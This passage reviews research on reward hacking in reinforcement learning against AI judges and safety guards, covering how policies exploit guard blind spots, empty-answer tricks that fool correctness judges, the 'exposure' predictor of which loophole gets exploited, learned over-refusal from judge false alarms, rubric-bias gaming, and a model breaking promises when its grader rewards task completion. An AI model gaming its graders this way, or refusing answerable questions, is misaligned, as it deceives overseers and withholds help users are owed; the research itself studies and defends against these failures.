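When Jev's version changed between the Llama and Qwen runs, repeating the offline checks cost $0.14 and gave 29 confident misses, again with no confident false alarms. Reapplying the threshold rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 items, but Lee and colleagues kept 0.93 because it still met the 95% target. Under their protocol, a team repeats the offline checks after a version update, and also repeats the training check for runs that use the new version. A different judge has to go through all four stages.

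### The share and the amount of passed harm

Once training starts, the judge cannot measure its own misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different setting, cost-saving systems in which one model checks another's answers. The error rate measured through the checking model stayed near 3% while the true rate rose as high as 32%.

Lee and colleagues therefore used two reference judges, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both scored every answer to a harmful prompt. From their labels, the researchers calculated two figures:

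- The *share* of passed harm is the fraction of harmful answers that the reward judge confidently passes. They call it the gate-pass rate.
- The *amount* of passed harm is the number of those confidently passed harmful answers divided by all answers to harmful prompts. They call it the passed-harm rate.

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers to harmful prompts early in training. Of these, 100 are harmful, and the judge confidently passes 15 of the harmful ones. Late in training, only 20 in 1,000 are harmful, and the judge confidently passes 5 of them. The judge's blind spot now contains 25% of the harmful answers, up from 15%, but the harmful answers in it have fallen from 1.5% to 0.5% of all answers. Lee and colleagues call this *concentration*. It happens here because training removed 82% of the harmful answers that the judge flagged or was unsure about, but only two-thirds of those it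 confidently passed.

If the late policy instead wrote 40 harmful answers and the judge confidently passed 25, the amount would rise to 2.5%. This would be *escape*, even though total harm would have fallen by more than half. The share rises in both cases, so only the amount distinguishes them.

The study compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. Learning has already begun in the first window, so its figures do not describe the untrained policy.

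### What training did to the blind spot

The table shows results from ten of the runs, in percent. The first three result columns use Qwen3Guard as the reference judge, and the last uses gpt-oss-120b.

| Policy and reward | Harmful answers | Share passed | Amount passed | Amount passed, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Jev probability, first seed | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
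| Llama, Jev probability, second seed | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Llama, with helpfulness, first seed | 7.7 → 3.0 | 16.1 → 15.2 | 1.25 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| Llama, with helpfulness, second seed | 13.2 → 1.7 | 10.9 → 27.8 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.45 |
| Qwen, Jev probability, first seed | 13.6 → 4.5 | 11.9 → 26.4 | 1.62 → 1.19 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| Qwen, Jev probability, second seed | 13.0 → 3.7 | 8.7 → 12.2 | 1.14 → 0.45 | 1.43 → 0.45 |
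| Llama, Jev yes/no, first seed | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Llama, Jev yes/no, second seed | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| Llama, WildGuard probability, first seed | 8.8 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 55.2 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| Llama, WildGuard probability, second seed | 10.1 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness score. Passed harm fell in all eleven by Qwen3Guard's labels, and seven of those falls were statistically significant. It fell in ten by gpt-oss's labels. The runs cover both policies, both versions of Jev, and several learning rates and KL weights, so the direction of the result does not depend on one setting.

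The size of the fall varies much more. In the first Llama run, the harm that Jev flagged or was unsure about fell by 72%, and the harm it confidently passed fell by 64%. In the second, the figures were 78% and 25%, so the harm Jev confidently passed fell far less than the rest.

The share of passed harm rose in 37 of the 44 comparisons Lee and colleagues made, which covered eleven runs under four definitions of harm (each reference judge alone, both together, or either one). The definitions overlap, so the comparisons are not independent. When an answer counted as harmful only if both judges classified it that way, the share rose in six of the eleven runs.

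### Probabilities compared with yes/no rewards

Turning Jev's probabilities into yes/no rewards reversed the result. Passed harm rose significantly in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. The judge was the same, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference.

One likely reason is that a probability can distinguish between answers that the judge would pass. Suppose a group contains seven refusals, each with a harm probability of 0.01, and one harmful answer with a probability of 0.06. All eight pass, so the yes/no reward gives each of them 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The probability reward gives the refusals 0.99 and the harmful answer 0.94. GRPO enlarges this small gap, giving the harmful answer an advantage of −2.47.

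Such small gaps can also be noise, so this helps only if Jev tends to give the harmful answers it misses slightly higher harm probabilities than real refusals. Jev usually ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.954 on WildGuardTest, but Lee and colleagues do not report how well it does so among the answers it confidently passes.

The numbers of uninformative groups fit this explanation. On Llama, the probability reward cut their share among harmful prompts from 92% to between 70% and 75%. The researchers also point out that when yes/no rewards differed within a group, their standard deviation was 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability reward. This larger spread should matter less, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

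The case against yes/no rewards still rests on two runs of one policy. When GPT-4o-mini gave yes/no verdicts on every answer, passed harm also rose on Llama, though not significantly, and fell slightly on Qwen. On Llama, the rise under yes/no verdicts was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. With Jev's yes/no reward, passed harm on those prompts rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 on the others. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and the change on health prompts was not significant as measured by gpt-oss.

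### The runs against WildGuard

The two reference judges gave different results for training against WildGuard. Measured with gpt-oss, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one seed, which was significant, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, which was not. It barely changed in either seed when measured with Qwen3Guard.

Most of the answers behind the rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. WildGuard probably passes them because of the refusal-phrase shortcut, which Feng and colleagues found to be strongest in this guard. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late answers of this kind Unsafe. It may have the same weakness, or gpt-oss may rate these answers as more harmful than they are. Some could also have received Qwen3Guard's Controversial label, which counts as safe in this study.

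An outside test gives gpt-oss some support. StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own trained grader, scores how much useful harmful content a model provides. The Llama policy's score rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031 after training against WildGuard. But its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%.

The gpt-oss figures suggest that training both removed harm and moved some of it to where WildGuard missed it. In the first seed, total harm (the amount WildGuard confidently passed, divided by its share of all harm) fell from about 9.8% of answers to about 3.0%. Harm that WildGuard flagged or did not pass confidently fell from about 8.8% to 1.0%, while the harm it confidently passed doubled. By the later window, WildGuard confidently passed two-thirds of the remaining harm.

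These levels are not directly comparable with Jev's, because the first stage set WildGuard's threshold at 0.99. Fewer answers can count as confident misses at that threshold, which makes the rise more notable. However, this significant result comes from one seed and relies on one reference judge's labels.

### The cost in helpfulness and refusals

The table shows the policies' results at the end of training, with the two seeds separated by a slash. All columns except StrongREJECT are in percent. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look dangerous. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions.

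| Policy and reward | Harmful answers, HarmBench | StrongREJECT score | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Wins, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7 | 0.018 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 0.009 / 0.013 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Jev yes/no | 16.3 / 16.7 | 0.021 / 0.022 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Delegation | 2.3 / 9.7 | 0.006 / 0.015 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
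| Jev with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 0.004 / 0.006 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| WildGuard probability | 4.0 / 6.3 | 0.046 / 0.031 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |
| Qwen before training | 24.0 | 0.051 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Jev probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.007 / 0.001 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Delegation | 6.0 / 23.7 | 0.001 / 0.056 | 74.3 / 17.7 | 13.3 / 20.0 |
| Jev with helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 0.001 / 0.009 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

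HarmBench alone would not have revealed the problem with yes/no rewards. Both Llama runs with those rewards gave far fewer harmful answers on it after training, even though the harm that Jev misses had increased.

The plain probability reward made the policies much less helpful. It required only that the policy not refuse harmless prompts, so a short, thin answer was enough. Llama's average AlpacaEval answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. Adding the helpfulness score raised the average to just over 300 tokens. With gpt-oss as the judge, the trained Llama was then better than the original, but the trained Qwen still lost more often than it won.

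Over-refusal remained a problem on Qwen. With the plain probability reward, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one seed and 76.9% in the other, even though the reward penalised refusals and the training prompts included borderline requests from the same collection. Llama refused less than before under the same reward. With the helpfulness score, both policies refused often in one seed and far less in the other, so two seeds are too few to show a reliable effect.

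The rate of harmful answers also varies widely within a run. In one of the runs against WildGuard, the model gave harmful answers to 38.3% of HarmBench requests at step 100, more than before training, then 14.0% at step 200 and 4.0% at step 300. In a Llama run rewarded by GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 73.0% to 1.7% between steps 100 and 200. Differences of a few percentage points between final checkpoints therefore mean little.

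### Sending uncertain answers to a stronger judge

When a cheap judge is unreliable, sending its uncertain cases to a more expensive model helps in some settings. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev choose the better of two answers and sent the choices it was uncertain about to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Jev's confidence was a less reliable guide to its accuracy when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

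During reward training, delegation sends only uncertain answers to the stronger judge, GPT-4o-mini, so harmful answers that Jev confidently passes never reach it. Delegation may even push the policy towards such answers, because they receive a reward of at least 0.93, while an uncertain harmful answer that GPT-4o-mini flags receives none. On Llama, passed harm rose in both delegation runs, from 1.58% to 2.59% and from 1.65% to 2.27%, but neither rise was significant. On Qwen, it fell slightly.

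Showing the confident misses to the stronger judge would not have helped much either. People later labelled as harmful ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten. Two far more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and no others.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap outside safety. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other text, and gave the same items to three general models. The general models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Perplexity's Decider, an open judge with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern less strongly, at 86.5% compared with 47.9%. The right answer may be unclear in many of these cases. Of Jev's 72 confident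 errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about.

Among the uncertain answers, GPT-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine that people labelled harmful and 58.1% of the harmless ones. These false positives probably explain why delegation raised Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 49.7% and 39.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the nine harmful answers and 25.8% of the harmless ones, so a better second judge would reduce this over-refusal. It would still not receive the harmful answers that the guard confidently labelled safe.

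A different measure of uncertainty might send more of them to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model to estimate how far each pair of answers lay from its training data, and sent the unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge. For the same number of calls to that judge, this worked better than choosing pairs at random, both on test sets and in training for general chat. Such a measure could in principle flag a confident verdict on an unfamiliar kind of answer. Lee and colleagues did not try it, because it compares pairs and Jev scores one answer at a time. It also wouldn't help where the stronger judge makes the same mistake.

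### How much of the passed harm was real

In the final stage, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe or Controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of these 60 (13.3%). Passed harm is measured using the Unsafe label, which Qwen3Guard had given to 18 of the 60. The final human label was "harmful" for two of those 18. Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, therefore overstated passed harm by a factor of seven to nine.

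The true figure is uncertain because the annotators' agreement was low (kappa 0.21) and one designated annotator's label decided most disagreements. If a "harmful" label from either annotator were enough, the share of the 60 answers counted as harmful would rise from 13.3% to 33.3%. None of the ten confident misses was labeled harmful by both annotators, so at least part of the blind spot seems to consist of answers that careful people disagree about.

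Qwen3Guard also missed some harm. Two of the ten confident misses were answers that both it and Jev had called safe. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the researchers estimate that about 0.1% of such answers are harmful. That is small, but nearly all late answers belong to this group. In the two audited runs, Qwen3Guard put late passed harm at 1.04% and 1.09%, which falls to about 0.12% if only one in nine of those answers is really harmful. The harm that both judges missed could be about as large. Each of these estimates depends on two harmful answers, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

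The audit covers only the end of training, so it cannot confirm that passed harm fell. If the reference judges overstated passed harm equally in both windows, the fall is real. But part of it could come from the policy writing fewer harmless answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly flags. This is less likely because a second reference judge also showed the fall in ten of the eleven runs, although the two judges' kappa with each other was only 0.56 to 0.62.

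The same doubt is stronger for the runs where passed harm rose, because no person labelled any of their answers. Some of the increases under the yes/no reward could come from a growing number of harmless health answers that Qwen3Guard labels Unsafe. For WildGuard, human labels on a few hundred of the answers that open with a refusal would show whether gpt-oss or Qwen3Guard was right about them.

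## Which of a judge's errors will a policy learn to use?

A judge can make many kinds of error, but training reinforces only the ones that the policy's own answers trigger. Testing the judge alone therefore does not show which error a policy will exploit. Most research on this question concerns judges that decide whether an answer to a mathematics or trivia question is correct, so applying it to safety verdicts takes some inference.

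### Accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, a general-purpose model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward of 1 if it judged that they matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting.

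The researchers then tried ten empty answers, some openers like these and some single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The judge from the failed run accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. Among small open models, Llama 3 8B accepted 76.9% and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%.

To fix the error, the researchers added examples of it to a judge's training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 labelled answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on all 180,000 examples accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, compared with 1.1% for a judge trained without the additions, so ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the problem. The additions helped more in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They barely changed the judge's agreement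 with people, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91 without them.

The repair has held up fairly well. When *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for new strings that fool judges, the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about 1% of a held-out set of them. A later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fool judges that write out their verdicts, while judges built only to classify remain robust. Newer general models vary in how often they accept empty answers. One Qwen model released in 2026, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each empty answer on at most 1.5% of problems, while another, with 35 billion, accepted a single punctuation mark on 84.7%.

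### Exposure

Those last two figures come from *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, in which Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, before training a policy, which pattern it would exploit. They started from a puzzle in earlier work. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters had accepted many empty answers in tests, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit them. After further training made the judge more accurate, a policy did exploit it.

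Their explanation is that a pattern needs two things to spread: the policy has to write it, and the judge has to accept it. A pattern's *exposure* is the number of rewarded answers it can expect per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern (the pattern's *propensity*), and *f* is the judge's false-pass rate for the pattern. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, 1.5% of them follow a pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.015 × 0.6, or about 2.3 rewarded answers per step. If the judge always accepts a second pattern but only 0.3% of the policy's answers follow it, the second pattern's exposure is only about 0.8, although a test of the judge alone would rank it as the greater danger.

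Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. They used the judge's verdict as the only reward, with no KL penalty. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. The researchers tracked 14 known patterns, including empty symbols, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and text imitating a system message.

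The policy by itself followed one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the shares rotated between seeds so that no pattern always had the largest share. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps.

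A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that followed it and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-pass rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

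Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-pass rate in predicting whether a given pattern would be exploited at all, with an AUC of 0.974 compared with 0.937. The judge's overall accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. This helps explain why policies exploited the improved judge in all three seeds on hard problems, but the original in only one. The improved judge was more accurate (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted one of the patterns on 63% of problems instead of 13%.

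The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than accidental contamination would produce. In each of six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either the false-pass rate or the propensity pointed to the other. The table shows one run of each pair.

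| Pattern | Propensity (%) | False-pass rate (%) | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1 | 61 | 3.3 | yes, step 60 |
| Unsupported claim to be correct | 0.6 | 90 | 1.4 | no |
| Single punctuation mark | 2.5 | 69 | 4.3 | yes, step 40 |
| Empty reasoning opener | 0.7 | 86 | 1.5 | no |
| Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.4 | 90 | 3.2 | yes, step 60 |
| Imitation of a system message | 1.9 | 30 | 1.4 | no |

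Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before exploitation begins, and for an exposure of 2.3, the fitted curve gives a start at around step 120.

The pattern with the highest exposure tends to spread first, but exposure does not predict what happens after that. In three of the six runs, the other planted pattern took over later, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, its false-pass rate sets the group's average. Another pattern can then gain only if its false-pass rate is higher and the policy still writes it sometimes.

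Fixing a single error delays exploitation only briefly. In four repeat runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, the policy started exploiting another only 10 to 20 steps later than it had found the first.

These results come from one small policy on one kind of problem. The low natural rates don't show that policies without planted patterns are safe. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed, and they do not describe planting any patterns in it.

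### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on a pool of hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a pool of easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread.

The judges were equally lenient on hard and easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the answers that followed a pattern in each pool. The difference comes from GRPO, which gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer of the others in its group pass. Early in training, the judges vulnerable to these patterns accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

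To spread, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's average answer. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time spreads on hard problems, where about 20% of answers pass, but fades on easy ones, where about 64% pass and writing a real solution gets more reward. Adjusting the score for this raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. The adjustment also fits one failed prediction, in which the pattern with the highest exposure never spread. The judge accepted that pattern on 30% of problems, hardly more than its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall.

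The hard and easy pools also drew on different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

### Which errors spread to new questions

A policy can exploit a judge's error on its training questions without doing anything similar on other questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or wrote "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each policy trained on 750 questions and was then tested on about as many new ones.

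The main judges were five open general-purpose models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each received the question and the answer, without a reference solution, and returned the probability that the answer was correct. They resemble many guard models in size and output, but they judge correctness rather than safety.

The researchers also built artificial graders whose errors they controlled. One accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen so that no model could predict which. After a policy was trained against it, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted on each training question and had learned nothing that helped it on other questions.

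The table compares several errors by how much of their effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

| Error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts unpredictable wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each question type | 4% |
| Accepts particular wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 17% to 27% |
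| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to certain question types | 77% to 87% |

Whether a policy learns to use a judge's error depends on whether it can recognise the error's pattern from the question or from the form of its own answer. It can apply a rule like "write a long answer" or "avoid this type of question" to anything, but a wrong date that the judge accepts for one battle doesn't help with a question about another. This fits the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, because a policy can give an empty opener as its answer to any question. In an extreme case from Yue and Vance, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

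### False alarms that become refusals

Through the same process, a judge's false alarms teach a policy to refuse. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, and policies trained against it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance made the judges stricter to teach the policies to admit ignorance. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only the 35% of answers it scored highest.

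Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96, but its threshold was above 0.98. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the 187 other questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before training, but only 1% of those about present-day capitals.

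The researchers then took an artificial grader that copied the rejections of another strict judge and set the twelve verdicts by hand, leaving the others unchanged.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs. Four false alarms among 750 questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in the category. Changing the twelve verdicts also raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90% with a less strict judge, which accepted about as many answers as a real answer key would.

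The policy often goes further than its judge. Llama still refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the strict judges would have accepted. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers on former-state capitals and 46% of those on present-day capitals. The policy trained against that judge widened the gap, refusing 89% of former-state capitals and 5% of present-day ones.

Llama could still name nearly all the capitals it had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 95% of them right. Its overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because policies trained with equally strict but random rejections refused about as many questions they could answer, though their refusals were spread more evenly.

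### Why a panel keeps shared errors

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is a vote among several. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of all five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The panel distinguished right from wrong answers better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Llama then refused 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 85%.

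Voting removes an error only if most of the judges don't make it. If each of five judges independently rejects 30% of right answers, a majority rejects about 16%. But if each rejects 70% of right answers on some topic, a majority rejects about 84%, so voting makes the problem worse. The judges also tended to doubt the same answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar result for much stronger models, where nine judges provided about as much independent information as two.

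A less strict panel might do better. At a looser setting, the panel rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, fewer than single judges with a similar rate of false passes did. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

### Errors in rubric scoring

Many developers now score open-ended answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to a rubric judge to study how policies exploit such judges. A judge with 27 billion parameters scored each answer from the policy, Qwen3-4B. A second copy of the judge checked the answer for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was there. The researchers could then see when the total reward rose but the first judge's score did not.

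They expected the policy to find a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. To measure that tendency, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
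|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| | output format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| | phrases of blessing | not given | not seen |
| Health questions | phrases of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| | particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| | output format | not given | not seen |

Within each task, the policy began using features with higher ratios sooner, probably because rewards for good answers also reinforce whatever usually comes with them. The researchers suspect that the policy wrote the two unexploited features too rarely to discover the bonus, which fits the exposure account. The policy was also slow to exploit the format bonus after discovering it. It produced that format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

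Exploiting a judge's bias could reduce the policy's real ability. On the health benchmark, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bonus but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. These biases were artificial and always gave the same bonus, whereas a real judge's biases are less consistent and occur together.

A rubric can also mislead a judge that applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated errors in checking criteria from gaps in the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric and the original policy's when they did not. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness, so the policy had met the stated criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric did not cover. A more accurate judge cannot fix such gaps. *Rubric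 Dropout* (2026) measures the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge does not. This measure would detect errors in checking but not gaps in the rubric.

### Learning to please the grader

Exposure describes a policy that finds errors by chance, but a capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87%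 of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. The grader's supposed preference shifted that model's choice of coding style by 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after it. These models are much larger than the policies in most experiments with small judges. If a policy does reason this way, its past answers are a poor guide to which errors it will find, because it could try a new pattern on purpose.

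### What would carry over to safety verdicts

The exposure formula should apply to any judge, and safety training has already produced a similar measurement. The passed-harm rate that Lee and colleagues tracked is in effect propensity times false-pass rate, for all kinds of harm together. In their runs against WildGuard, this rate was about 1% early in training, as measured by gpt-oss. With roughly 100 answers to harmful prompts per step, about one harmful answer was rewarded each step, without anyone planting it. The 1.92 level probably does not transfer, because it comes from a single pattern under yes/no rewards with no KL penalty.

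Harmful prompts resemble easy mathematics problems in that a policy can easily pass on nearly any of them by refusing. If 90% of a policy's answers pass and the guard accepts a certain style of harmful answer 70% of the time, that style does worse than average and should become less common. A style that the guard almost always accepts would still gain whenever the guard flags another answer in the group, which may be part of why passed harm rose under Jev's yes/no reward. Penalising refusals on harmful prompts makes passing answers rarer and a false pass more valuable, so it could recreate the conditions of the hard mathematics problems.

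A guard is right to call empty answers safe, so a helpfulness reward is needed to prevent them. For a guard, the closer counterpart of an empty opener is wording that hides harm on any topic, such as the refusal phrase that WildGuard treats as a sign of safety. Yue and Vance's results suggest that a policy would extend such wording to new requests, unlike an answer that exploits a guard's mistake about one particular fact.

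A judge's false alarms might lead a policy to over-refuse. If the judge flags most harmless answers about drug interactions, for example, the policy might learn to refuse the whole subject. Yue and Vance looked for such a pattern by having two judges score answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. The judges' false alarms were not concentrated in any category, so the researchers could not test the idea and trained no policy on the task. The risk also depends on how the reward uses the judge's verdict. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the harm verdict does not affect the reward on harmless prompts, so false alarms on those prompts cannot train the policy to refuse.

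## Are larger judges, or judges that reason first, harder to exploit?

When a policy exploits its judge's errors, a team can switch to a larger judge or to one that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Larger judges usually delay exploitation. The evidence on reasoning is mixed, partly because the reference judges in the studies also had weaknesses. Almost all of it comes from general chat and creative writing, not from safety training.

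### How the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. Human labels for every answer would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of these *proxies* and scored the policy's answers with the gold model, without using those scores in the reward.

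The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then fell. One formula fits its path during reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*R* is the policy's gain in gold score since the start of training. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, so it grows as training changes the policy. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how much of that improvement disappears as *d* grows.

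The gain is largest when *d* equals *e* to the power (α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and returns to its starting value at a distance of 7.4. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is later and higher, at a distance of 4.5 with a gain of 1.79.

As the proxies grew, α stayed almost constant and β fell smoothly. A larger reward model therefore lets a policy train for longer and reach a higher peak gold score, but that score still eventually falls if β is above zero. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers that no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also found that, in mathematics, policies fooled the larger judge in a model family less deeply.

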